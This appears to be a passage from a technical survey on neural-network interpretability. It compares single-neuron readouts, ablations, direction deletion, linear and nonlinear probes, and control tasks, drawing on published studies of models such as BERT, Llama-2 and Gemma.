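Radford and colleagues relied on such a gain when they concluded that a single neuron held almost everything their network retained about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) measured the other neurons directly in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. Using the weights Radford and colleagues had released, they fitted separate logistic regression probes to all the neurons, the sentiment neuron alone, and all the neurons except that one.

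| Accuracy (%) | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Sentiment neuron removed | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and the remaining neurons were more accurate than that neuron alone on all four datasets. On the Treebank, accuracy rose slightly without it. Donnelly and Roegiest suggest that the neuron hinders the probe there, but the rise amounts to about two sentences in a test set of fewer than 2,000.

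They then removed neurons from the Treebank probe one at a time, starting with those with the largest weights. Accuracy stayed above the sentiment neuron's until only about 100 neurons were left, the ones the full probe had weighted least. They also trained 1,000 probes on random sets of 100 neurons. Most of these probes beat the sentiment neuron, whose accuracy was in the lower tail of their results. Including the sentiment neuron can't explain this, since a random set of 100 would contain it only about 2 percent of the time.

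The neurons seem to hold much of the same information. If a readout from the sentiment neuron and a readout from the other neurons had independent noise, their accuracies on IMDB would imply a combined accuracy of about 97 percent. The actual combined accuracy was 92.28 percent, so the two readouts must make many of the same mistakes. Some of these mistakes may be unavoidable. Donnelly and Roegiest found that many misclassified reviews expressed their opinion indirectly, such as one that compared a film to several authors and directors thrown into a blender.

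Another of their tests suggests that the neurons share errors. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Treebank test sentence lowered the accuracy of the probe on all 4,096 neurons from 91.76 to 52.17 percent. Having thousands of neurons gave little protection because one late word could cause errors in so many of them at once. A probe that used each neuron's average over the whole text still scored 89.13 percent.

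These results refute the claim that one number holds almost all the information about sentiment. The neuron is still largely sufficient on its own, classifying 85 to 91 percent of reviews correctly. It is also unlikely to be a fluke of one training run, because Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new copy of the network and again found a strong sentiment neuron, with positive and negative reversed, as in Nvidia's reproduction.

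Donnelly and Roegiest's result is also consistent with Radford and colleagues' use of the neuron to control the sentiment of generated reviews. Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the neuron only from the recorded activations they gave to the probe, after the network had read the review with the neuron in place. In a recurrent network, each neuron's next value depends on the previous values of the others, so some of the other 4,095 neurons may have received their information about sentiment from the sentiment neuron. Testing this would require removing that neuron while the network reads.

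### Refitting the readout or leaving it fixed

Donnelly and Roegiest fitted a new probe after each deletion, so they measured what information the remaining neurons contained. Ablating a neuron in a running model instead tests whether the later layers depend on it, because those layers keep the weights they learned when the neuron was present. Gurnee and colleagues ran this kind of test when they set the French neuron to zero.

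As with the hundred equally weak neurons earlier, much of the accuracy lost when a neuron is set to zero can come from keeping the old cut-off. In the layer with one strong neuron, suppose every neuron averages zero in one class and is higher in the other by its shift. The best probe weights each neuron by its shift, which puts the cut-off at 5.9, halfway between average totals of 0 and 11.8. Setting the strong neuron to zero lowers the higher average to 3.96 but leaves the cut-off at 5.9, and accuracy falls from 96 to 58 percent. A new probe trained on the other 99 neurons would score 84 percent.

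If we set the strong neuron to its overall average of 1.4 instead of zero, the old cut-off is still halfway between the two classes, and the old probe also scores 84 percent. So the neuron looks essential or merely useful depending on whether we refit the probe and which value we substitute.

Refitting usually reveals a lot of redundancy. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) grouped BERT's 9,984 coordinates by how strongly their values correlated, kept one random coordinate per group, and trained new classifiers on those. They could discard 85 percent of the coordinates without losing accuracy, and 92 percent in XLNet, a similar model. However, coordinates with a correlation of only about 0.3 could end up in the same group. The BERT result therefore shows that about 1,500 varied coordinates are enough for these tasks, but not that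 the other 8,500 are copies or that BERT itself could run without them.

### Do selective neurons matter more?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, kept the rest of the network fixed. They tested whether neurons that respond mainly to one class matter more to an image classifier than other neurons. They measured a neuron's selectivity as

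$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over the other classes. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. They then set each neuron to zero and measured how much the network's test loss rose. (In a convolutional network, they treated a whole feature map, one detector applied across the image, as a neuron.)

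Selectivity predicted the damage poorly. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, where 1 would mean the most selective neurons always mattered most. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so selective neurons tended to matter less. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. The researchers got similar results when they replaced selectivity with mutual information, which also counts small amounts of information a neuron carries about many classes.

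They acknowledge that they tested selectivity for classes only. A neuron that detects wheels may respond to cars, bicycles and trucks, so it can get a low selectivity score even though it has a clear meaning.

Their measure of damage also averaged over every class. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that this average hides what selective neurons do. They studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. When they removed a neuron that responded to beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing that neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. A neuron's selectivity predicted the largest loss in any single class well, although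 it predicted the overall loss as poorly as Morcos and colleagues had found.

The largest of 365 losses will always make a neuron seem more important than the average loss does, so a comparison with random neurons is more convincing. Removing the five neurons that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. The two papers are compatible, since a neuron can be nearly irrelevant to a network's average accuracy and still be important for recognizing one class, such as youth hostels.

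Neither experiment can show whether a network needs selective neurons at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that ablation tests a network that learned with the neuron present, and that it can miss an important property shared by several neurons. They instead trained image classifiers with a loss term that penalised selectivity. In one network, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose from 51.6 to 53.6 percent. In another, they cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 and accuracy fell by only 2 percentage points. When they rewarded selectivity instead, accuracy got worse.

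The networks could have avoided the penalty by moving the same selectivity onto directions that combine several neurons. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted combinations of neurons and found that these had become less selective too. So these classifiers can work without much of the class selectivity they normally learn, both in single neurons and in combinations of them. The penalty did not apply to the output layer, which has to separate the classes.

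The importance of selective neurons may also change during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing them does more damage early on than later.

### How networks come to rely less on one neuron

Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that generalise well depend less on individual neurons. They trained 200 networks with the same design on the same photographs and removed neurons in random order. The five that did best on new images withstood the removals better than the five that did worst. Networks that had to memorise randomly shuffled labels were especially fragile.

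Dropout encourages redundancy directly. It switches off a random fraction of neurons at each training step, so copying information to several neurons makes a network less vulnerable to their loss. Morcos and colleagues argue that dropout does not encourage more copies than the network needs for this. They trained networks with dropout rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent, some on correct labels and some on shuffled ones. All of them tolerated losing about the same fraction of neurons as dropout had removed in training. Beyond that, the networks trained on shuffled labels failed much sooner than those trained on correct labels.

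When neurons can substitute for each other, removing them one at a time can understate their importance. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes a finding that removing two neurons together often does more damage than the sum of removing each alone. We would expect this if the two neurons were copies, since the network could still use one after losing the other.

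*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* identifies six MLP neurons, in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", the model gave its preferred next word an average probability of 0.57. Removing all six neurons changed that probability by 0.42 on average, while removing six random neurons usually changed the predictions very little. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage. The paper compares them to voters, because the outcome changes only when several are missing.

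In the reverse test, the researchers kept the six neurons and four others that are important on a large share of all prompts, and set the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those six layers to zero. The probability of the preferred word changed by only 0.08. As a group, then, the six are necessary and close to sufficient for this task, although no single one is necessary. The sufficiency applies only to the MLPs in those six layers, since the attention blocks and the other layers ran as usual.

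### Deleting a probe's direction

Researchers often use the same logic for directions. They fit a probe and delete its direction from the activations while the model runs. If performance drops a lot, they conclude that the model needed the variable. They take a small drop as evidence that it didn't. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion usually leaves the variable in the layer.

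Jiang trained five kinds of small network, including transformers and recurrent networks, on three tasks:

- tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of 1s so far (parity);
- tracking the order of three objects as they are rearranged;
- tracking how deeply a sequence of brackets is nested.

In each network, Jiang fitted a linear probe for the correct answer and deleted its direction by computing $h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\hat w$, where $\hat w$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. Jiang then fitted a new probe to what remained. The new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's in 58 of the 60 cases (four training runs for each network and task). For one transformer on the bracket task, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion.

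For example, suppose a layer has two coordinates and stores a variable $y$ in both, as $(y, y)$, and a probe reads the first. Deleting that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, so a new probe can still read $y$ from the second. The model fails if its next layer reads the first coordinate, even though $y$ is still there, but works as before if that layer reads the second. Both happened in Jiang's networks. Deleting one direction reduced accuracy by nearly a third on the brackets task and by less than 5 percent on the other two tasks.

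To address this, Jiang repeatedly fitted a probe and deleted its direction until no linear probe did better than chance or 100 of the layer's 128 directions had been deleted. Deleting many directions would damage any model, so Jiang also deleted random sets of the same size for comparison. The table gives the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that each deletion removed.

| Task and network | Directions deleted | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
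|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 95% | 0% |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 97% | 0% |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 46% | 0% |
| Order of objects, transformer | 96 | 97% | 4% |
| Brackets, transformer | 32 | 83% | 4% |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 93% | 59% |

(Mamba and Mamba-2 are recurrent designs; the numbers of directions are averages over four runs.) For parity, the networks depended heavily on directions that a probe could read, although deleting them one at a time had suggested that none mattered. In the last row, deleting 100 random directions alone removed more than half of the accuracy, which is why the control is necessary.

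However, the control matches only the number of directions, not how much the activations vary along them. Jiang did match the variance for single deletions, and deleting the random directions did almost no harm. In pretrained models with 768 coordinates, Jiang's procedure deleted up to 256 directions but rarely reduced a probe to chance, so it probably underestimates how much those models depend on the variable.

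In one run that went against the pattern, a Mamba network still solved the task after 23 deletions, even though a new probe for parity scored 0.514, where chance is 0.5. The network may have held parity in a form that can't be recovered by any weighted sum. So a variable doesn't always have to be linearly readable at a given layer for a model to use it.

Deleting one direction is enough to stop linear probes from reading parity, so the 66 to 100 deletions don't show how many directions hold it. *LEACE* proved that no linear probe can beat a constant guess once the class means are equal. For a variable with two values, deleting the difference $d$ between the class means makes them equal. In the two-coordinate example, $d$ points along $(1, 1)$, and deleting it removes both copies of $y$ at once. Jiang instead deleted the directions of the probes' weights. These usually point towards $W^{-1}d$,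 and deleting that direction leaves part of the difference behind, which is why so many deletions were needed.

### Good rankings and good classifiers

Many methods rank a layer's neurons by how strongly they relate to a variable. To evaluate a ranking, researchers usually train a probe on the top k neurons and report its accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) points out that a strong probe can make a bad ranking look good, and that even a good ranking may pick out neurons the model doesn't use.

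They studied attributes such as tense and gender in nine languages, using three layers of a multilingual version of BERT, which gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. (Their "neurons" are residual coordinates.) They compared three ways of ranking them:

- by the size of their weights in a linear probe;
- by the greedy Gaussian search of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues;
- by how much their averages differ between the classes, which they call Probeless because it needs no probe.

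They then paired each ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian probe, and also tried random and reversed rankings. If accuracy reflected the ranking, the best-first order should always have won, but it didn't in about half of the combinations. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random coordinates, or even with the lowest-ranked ones, than the linear probe did with its highest-ranked ones. In other cases the Gaussian probe failed and the linear probe won with a random or reversed ranking. The Gaussian probe was better at memorising each word's label, which raised its accuracy whichever coordinates it used. For small sets, the linear probe also did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own.

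Antverg and Belinkov tested which coordinates BERT uses by changing some of them and letting the later layers run. In most combinations, they could set about 400 of the 768 coordinates to zero in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in later layers, without causing more errors. Shifting each selected coordinate towards its average for another value of the attribute, for instance from masculine to feminine, had a larger effect. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 coordinates in the Probeless ranking made 49 percent of BERT's predictions wrong, and 37 percent of all predictions were the right word with the wrong gender. Zeroing the same 50 made 1 percent wrong and changed no genders.

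Probeless usually had the highest rate of changing the attribute and needed the fewest coordinates, although its results in the probing tests were only middling. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the coordinates that encode an attribute only partly overlap with those the model uses. Shifting the coordinates showed that BERT responds to them, which zeroing them had not shown.

But this test may also favour Probeless, which ranks coordinates by the difference between their class averages, because the test shifts each coordinate by a multiple of that same difference. It shifted the top coordinate by up to eight times the difference, so the effect on BERT may not reflect how it uses that coordinate in ordinary text. For English tense, the linear ranking changed the attribute slightly more often than Probeless in all three layers, but it needed more coordinates to do so.

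Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, confirmed how little accuracy says about a ranking. They trained probes to recognise individual parts of speech from BERT's coordinates, with chance at 50 percent:

| Coordinates chosen by | Accuracy with 30 | Accuracy with 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with a penalty on squared weights | 95% | 98% |
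| Probeless | 92% | 96% |
| Random choice | 81% | 92% |

A random choice of 100 coordinates scored within 6 points of the 100 chosen by the best ranking. As with the sentiment neuron, many coordinates carry some of the information, so a high score is weak evidence that the chosen ones are special.

Fan and colleagues proposed scoring each ranking by its agreement with the others. For each pair of the six methods they compared, they divided the number of top coordinates both methods chose by the number either chose. Probeless had the highest average overlap, at 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the Gaussian method and 0.02 for a random ranking. The researchers acknowledge that a correct method can score low if the others resemble one another. Three of the six were logistic regressions that differed only in how they penalised large weights, and one of those combined the penalties of the other two.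 Agreement also can't show whether BERT uses the chosen coordinates, because all six methods rank them only by how activations relate to labels.

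## How single-neuron, linear and nonlinear readouts compare

Fan and colleagues kept the probe linear and varied which coordinates it could use. Other researchers keep the activations the same and vary the readout, from one neuron to a weighted sum of all coordinates to a small neural network. Each readout can compute anything the previous one can. A single-neuron readout is a special case of a linear probe, and a ReLU network can compute any weighted sum $z$, because ReLU$(z)$ − ReLU$(-z)$ = $z$. With unlimited training data, scores should therefore not fall from one readout to the next. When a nonlinear probe scores below a linear one, the lower score comes from how the probe was fitted, not from the activations.

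### Places and dates in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) compared linear and nonlinear probes on six datasets of names. They ran each name through Meta's Llama-2 models and stored the residual stream vector at the name's last token. The linear probe was ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum with a penalty on large weights. The nonlinear probe was a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons. The table gives held-out R-squared for the 70-billion-parameter model, 60 percent of the way through its layers.

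| What the probe predicts | Names in dataset | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Location of places in the US | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Location of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Year a historical figure died | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Publication date of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

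The nonlinear probe scored higher than the linear probe in 9 of 18 comparisons across three model sizes and six datasets. Its largest gain was 0.020, and its largest loss was 0.097, on headlines in the smallest model. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can decode them.

The gain on world places is small but may be real. It appeared in all three models, and in the largest it cut the unexplained variance by about a sixth, from 8.9 to 7.4 percent. The loss on New York is probably due to overfitting, since many of the places are obscure and the dataset is the smallest of the six.

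Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, also found that linear probes matched nonlinear ones. They used the probes to predict the spatial relation in sentences such as "The cup is above the table". But the linear probes were already nearly perfect, so nonlinear probes had little room to do better. The sentences also state the relation outright, which makes this an easier test than recalling where a city is.

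### A neuron for release dates

Gurnee and Tegmark then looked for single neurons that track place or time by searching for MLP neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as the linear probe. One of these, neuron 3610 in layer 19 of the 7-billion-parameter model, had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

If we treat 0.77 as an ordinary correlation, a line fitted to this neuron would have an R-squared of about 0.59. At about the same depth in the same model, the linear probe scored 0.788 and the nonlinear probe 0.746. The neuron would therefore explain about three-quarters as much variance as the linear probe, the best of the three readouts. The gap is much larger than for the sentiment neuron, which came within a percentage point of the full linear probe on film reviews.

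The comparison also slightly favors single neurons. The researchers plotted these neurons against place and time by multiplying the residual stream by each neuron's weights. This measures a direction the neuron reads or writes, before any nonlinearity. They also needed a probe trained on labels to find the neurons. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest treating the probe's score as an approximate upper bound on how well the model represents a variable and a single neuron's score as a lower bound.

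The neuron affects the model's output. The researchers gave the model prompts such as a song title and artist followed by "was written in 19", and fixed the neuron at a range of values. This changed the decade the model predicted for each of the three works they show. But when they set the neuron to zero on Wikipedia text, only two of the ten largest increases in loss were at digits of a year. Most of the others were in the names of songs and albums, such as the word after "the group's seventh studio album". The neuron may help the model recall facts about music and films more generally, not only their dates.

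### Five methods on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks. The tasks included recognising whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a person is a basketball player. The main experiments used the residual stream of Google's Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. For each task, the researchers fitted five kinds of probe to as many as 1,024 examples:

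- logistic regression on all coordinates;
- logistic regression after PCA;
- k-nearest neighbours, which gives a text the most common label among the training texts with the most similar activations;
- boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones;
- neural networks with one to three hidden layers.

They tried ten settings of each method. In layer 20, where these methods did best overall, logistic regression had the highest test AUC on more tasks than any other method. The three nonlinear methods can represent patterns that logistic regression cannot, so on most of these tasks any such patterns were too weak to outweigh the added difficulty of fitting them.

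A comparison of this size has to account for methods that score best by chance. Suppose five methods all have a true AUC of 0.90, and each method's test score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the five scores will average about 0.923. Adding five more methods that are no better raises that average to about 0.931, so the new methods will seem to have helped.

Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by choosing both the settings and the method on validation data, separate from the test data, and reporting only the chosen method's test score. In the example, the method with the luckiest validation score would still average 0.90 on the test, because luck on one set of examples does not carry over to another. A new method raises the average only if researchers can use validation scores to identify the tasks on which it is truly better.

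### Sparse autoencoder features as readouts

Kantamneni and colleagues tested a new method, a probe on sparse autoencoder features. They ranked features by how much their average activation differed between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. If features correspond to concepts better than raw coordinates do, such a probe should need fewer examples.

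When the researchers added autoencoder probes to the five existing methods, one of them had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test AUC fell slightly. The new probes also gave no improvement on average when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. In a direct comparison on last-token activations, they beat the other methods on only 2.2 percent of datasets. The researchers chose the autoencoders and the number of features partly by test score, which should have favoured the new probes, though the choice of layer favoured the old ones.

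A readout from a single feature can score well on an ordinary test and still do much worse on texts unlike its training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. On most datasets where the test texts differed in this way from the training texts, logistic regression on all coordinates held up better than the feature probes.

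Fewer features helped in one case. The researchers suspected errors in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and a majority vote of three language models differed from 25 percent of its labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, one feature matched the vote more often than a probe on 128 features did, and both matched it more often than logistic regression on all coordinates. A readout with few weights has less capacity to learn the mistakes in its training labels.

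### Where the probe reads

Changing which tokens a probe reads can matter more than changing the probe's form. Gurnee and Tegmark predicted the dates of headlines noticeably better when they added a full stop to each headline and probed the full stop instead of the last word.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested a probe that learns which tokens to read:

$$\Big[\operatorname{softmax}_t(x_t \cdot q)\Big] \cdot \Big[x_t \cdot v\Big].$$

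Here $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$. The weights $v$ give each token a score, and the weights $q$ determine how much each score counts. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The shares depend on the activations, so the probe is nonlinear, but it still scores each token with a weighted sum. Its AUC was higher than that of logistic regression on the last token for recognising places in Manhattan (0.872 versus 0.780) and for hate speech (0.812 versus 0.722), but lower for recognising politicians (0.954 versus 0.981).

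This probe also weakened the evidence for sparse autoencoders. Probes that used each autoencoder feature's highest value anywhere in the text beat last-token methods on 19.6 percent of datasets. That share fell to 8.7 percent when the competing methods could also read every token, so most of the apparent advantage had come from reading more of the text.

### Two cases where nonlinear probes won

*More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) tested two smaller language models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion), and found that nonlinear neural network probes were clearly and consistently better than linear ones at locating cities. The gap was larger in GPT-Neo. The nonlinear probes' error fell quickly as neurons were added to each hidden layer, then levelled off, and using more than three hidden layers brought almost no further gain. Chen and colleagues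 point out that their results differ from what Gurnee and Tegmark found in Llama-2.

One possible reason is that latitude and longitude are hard to express as weighted sums. Suppose a model stored each city as a point on a globe, with three coordinates that a linear probe could read perfectly. A point's height above the equator's plane is proportional to the sine of its latitude, so latitude is a curved function of that height. Longitude also jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific, although the places on either side are neighbours. A nonlinear probe can correct for both. Chen and colleagues trained some probes to minimise distance on the Earth's surface, which avoids penalising them for the jump, but a linear probe's outputs are still weighted sums.

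That can't be the whole explanation, because Gurnee and Tegmark also predicted latitude and longitude and saw little gain. The set-ups differed in other ways too. Chen and colleagues averaged activations over all the tokens of a prompt instead of reading the last token of the name. They also added each city's administrative district, as in "London, Ontario". Their cross-validation could split a district's cities between the training and validation data. A flexible probe could then learn where each district is from the training cities and use its location to place the validation cities.

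The other case is a study of CLIP, which matches images with captions. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) trained probes on captions to identify a spatial relation such as "on" or "behind". The probes used the token at the end of the caption, which CLIP uses to summarise it. Garg and Shani then replaced the relation with another and checked whether the probe identified the new one. The score is the share of edited captions the probe classified correctly, minus the 1 in 16 expected by chance.

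| Input to the probe | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 0.045 | 0.214 |
| Layer 4 | 0.111 | 0.177 |
| Layer 8 | 0.070 | 0.111 |
| Layer 10 | 0.057 | 0.053 |
| Layer 12 (last) | 0.066 | 0.086 |
| Word counts, without CLIP | 0.359 | 0.218 |

The nonlinear probe, a network with two hidden layers, had a large advantage in layer 2 and almost none by layer 10. With 242 test captions, the 0.02 difference in the last layer could easily be chance.

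The last row shows how much poor fitting can lower a flexible probe's score. "Beneath" has its own word count, so a weighted sum can use it directly to identify the relation. With about 1,200 training captions, the neural network scored 0.14 lower than the linear probe.

When Garg and Shani read from the relation's own tokens in the last layer, a linear probe scored 0.930 out of a possible 0.938, so recovering the relation there did not require a nonlinear readout. CLIP had kept the word's identity at its own position but passed little of it on to the summary token.

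### Weekdays on a circle

Some variables have a natural shape that is not a line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports that language models arrange the days of the week, and the months, in circles. We can write such an arrangement for the days as

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi i}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi i}{7}\right), \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, 6,$$

where Monday is 0 and Sunday is 6. Whether a linear probe succeeds on this circle depends on what we ask it to predict.

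A linear readout can detect any single day. For Wednesday, it measures how far each point lies in Wednesday's direction. Wednesday scores 1, Tuesday and Thursday score 0.62, and the other days score less, so a cut-off of 0.8 separates Wednesday from the rest.

Predicting the day's number, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, is harder because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but have the most distant numbers. The best weighted sum has an R-squared of 0.66, while a nonlinear probe could reach 1. A linear probe also can't pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday as a group, because a single cut-off divides the circle into two arcs, and any such division gets at least two of the seven days wrong.

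So a nonlinear probe can outperform a linear probe on a task even when a linear probe can read the underlying concept from the layer. In both of the harder tasks, a linear probe could identify the day perfectly, and the nonlinear probe only converted the day into a different label.

Researchers also disagree about the shape of the representation of weekdays. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tests it in Llama-3.1-8B with 6,720 prompts that leave the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." A mixture of two days could follow the ring through the days between them or cut across its interior, and sentences that name only one day can't distinguish the two.

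### A curved code or a probe that does the work

When a nonlinear probe outperforms a linear one, the model may represent the variable in a curved form that its later layers can use. Or the model may represent only the information needed to compute the variable, and the probe does the computation.

The weekday experiments give an example. The models had to complete "Two days from Monday is". Suppose that at some layer the activations contain the angle $a$ for Monday and the angle $b$ for a shift of two days, but the model has not yet added them. The answer's position on the circle includes the coordinate

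$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b.$$

A weighted sum can't multiply two coordinates, so a linear probe can't compute this addition. A neural network probe can approximate the products, so it can answer "Wednesday" before the model has worked it out, or even if the model never does. GPT-2 represents days and months as circles but does very poorly on these tasks, so having those representations is not enough to produce the answer.

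Linear probes can also supply information that the model lacks. Gurnee and Tegmark describe how a model that represented only which country each place is in could still appear to contain a map. If each country had its own direction, a linear probe could learn the country's latitude from the labels and use it as the weight on that direction. The probe would then put every place at the centre of its country.

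To test this, they left out one country at a time when training the probe. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so random guessing scores 0.5. In the largest model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when a place's country was left out of the training data. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction from the average of the training data, but not at the right distance. The researchers take this as weak evidence that the model has its own map and the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude. Leaving out whole centuries of historical figures had much less effect on predicted dates, with the error rising only from 0.115 to 0.119.

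Another test is to change the activations and see whether the model's output changes. Chen and colleagues moved GPT-Neo's activations in the direction that most increased their probe's error about a city's location. The model's accuracy at naming the city's country fell by about 0.50, to almost zero. When they moved the activations to reduce the probe's error, accuracy rose by only 0.002, which they suggest is because the model was already close to its best. But moving activations far enough can also damage them in ways unrelated to location, so the large fall is weaker evidence than the small rise.

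### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) sets out a baseline for memorisation by probes. A flexible probe that labels parts of speech could memorise that "walk" is usually a verb without using anything the model has computed about the sentence.

In the matching control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and relabels the text accordingly, so "walk" might be an adjective wherever it appears. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A probe that scores 97 percent on the real task and 92 percent on the control has a selectivity of 5 points, while one that scores 96 and 70 percent has a selectivity of 26.

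In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, linear probes were about as accurate as neural-network probes at identifying parts of speech, and more selective. Neural-network probes were more accurate at the harder task of finding which words depend on each other. Hewitt and Liang could make these probes more selective in ways that made them only slightly less accurate, but dropout, the most common way to restrain them, often didn't help. These results are a good reason to try a linear probe first, but they don't justify assuming that every nonlinear gain comes from memorisation.

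Selectivity has problems too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but has the same label everywhere in a control task. The best possible probe for the control task therefore only memorises each word's label, so the control is an odd comparison for a task that depends on context.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where selectivity gave the wrong answer. Its method scored 74.48 percent on a control task with random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. That small gap made it the least selective method compared, although another test in the paper had found the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels are unrelated to the activations. The labels depend on which word is present, and activations usually contain that information, so a high control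 score may partly reflect what the model encodes.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how briefly the labels can be described given the activations. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule scores worse than one that finds a simple rule quickly, even if both are equally accurate in the end. The paper reports that, unlike selectivity, this measure does not depend on tuning the probe.

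Researchers still use control tasks, and more recent ones target particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To test for this, the paper trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes beat their controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, so they detect more than position.

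### How many labelled examples

A readout with more weights needs more examples to set them. We can estimate how much this matters in a layer with 4,096 neurons and independent noise. One strong neuron shifts by 2.8 standard deviations between the classes, and each of the others shifts by 0.05. Suppose we know each neuron's spread but have to estimate the shifts from $n$ examples per class. A linear probe that weights each neuron by its estimated shift has a separation of about

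$$\frac{D^2}{\sqrt{D^2 + 4096 \times 2/n}},$$

where $D^2 = 18.1$ is the squared separation of the whole layer. The second term under the root comes from errors in the 4,096 estimated weights. For comparison, a single-neuron readout picks the neuron with the largest estimated shift. The table assumes ideal cut-offs.

| Examples per class | Chosen single neuron | Linear probe on all neurons |
|---|---|---|
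| 5 | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 92% | 67% |
| 100 | 92% | 82% |
| 500 | 92% | 94% |
| 5,000 | 92% | 98% |

With five examples per class, we would pick the wrong neuron about a quarter of the time, so the first figure is below 92 percent. The linear probe overtakes the single neuron at about 350 examples per class. If no strong neuron existed, the single-neuron readout would stay near 50 percent however many examples we had.

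This example makes linear probes look worse than they usually are with few labels, because real activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions and researchers penalise large weights. Sun and colleagues' dense probe did well with only 90 training tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues tried 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples and found no size at which sparse autoencoder probes improved the average. With the smallest sets, though, many methods had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke those ties in favour of the sparse autoencoder probes. At those sizes, validation scores could not show which of the tied methods was better.

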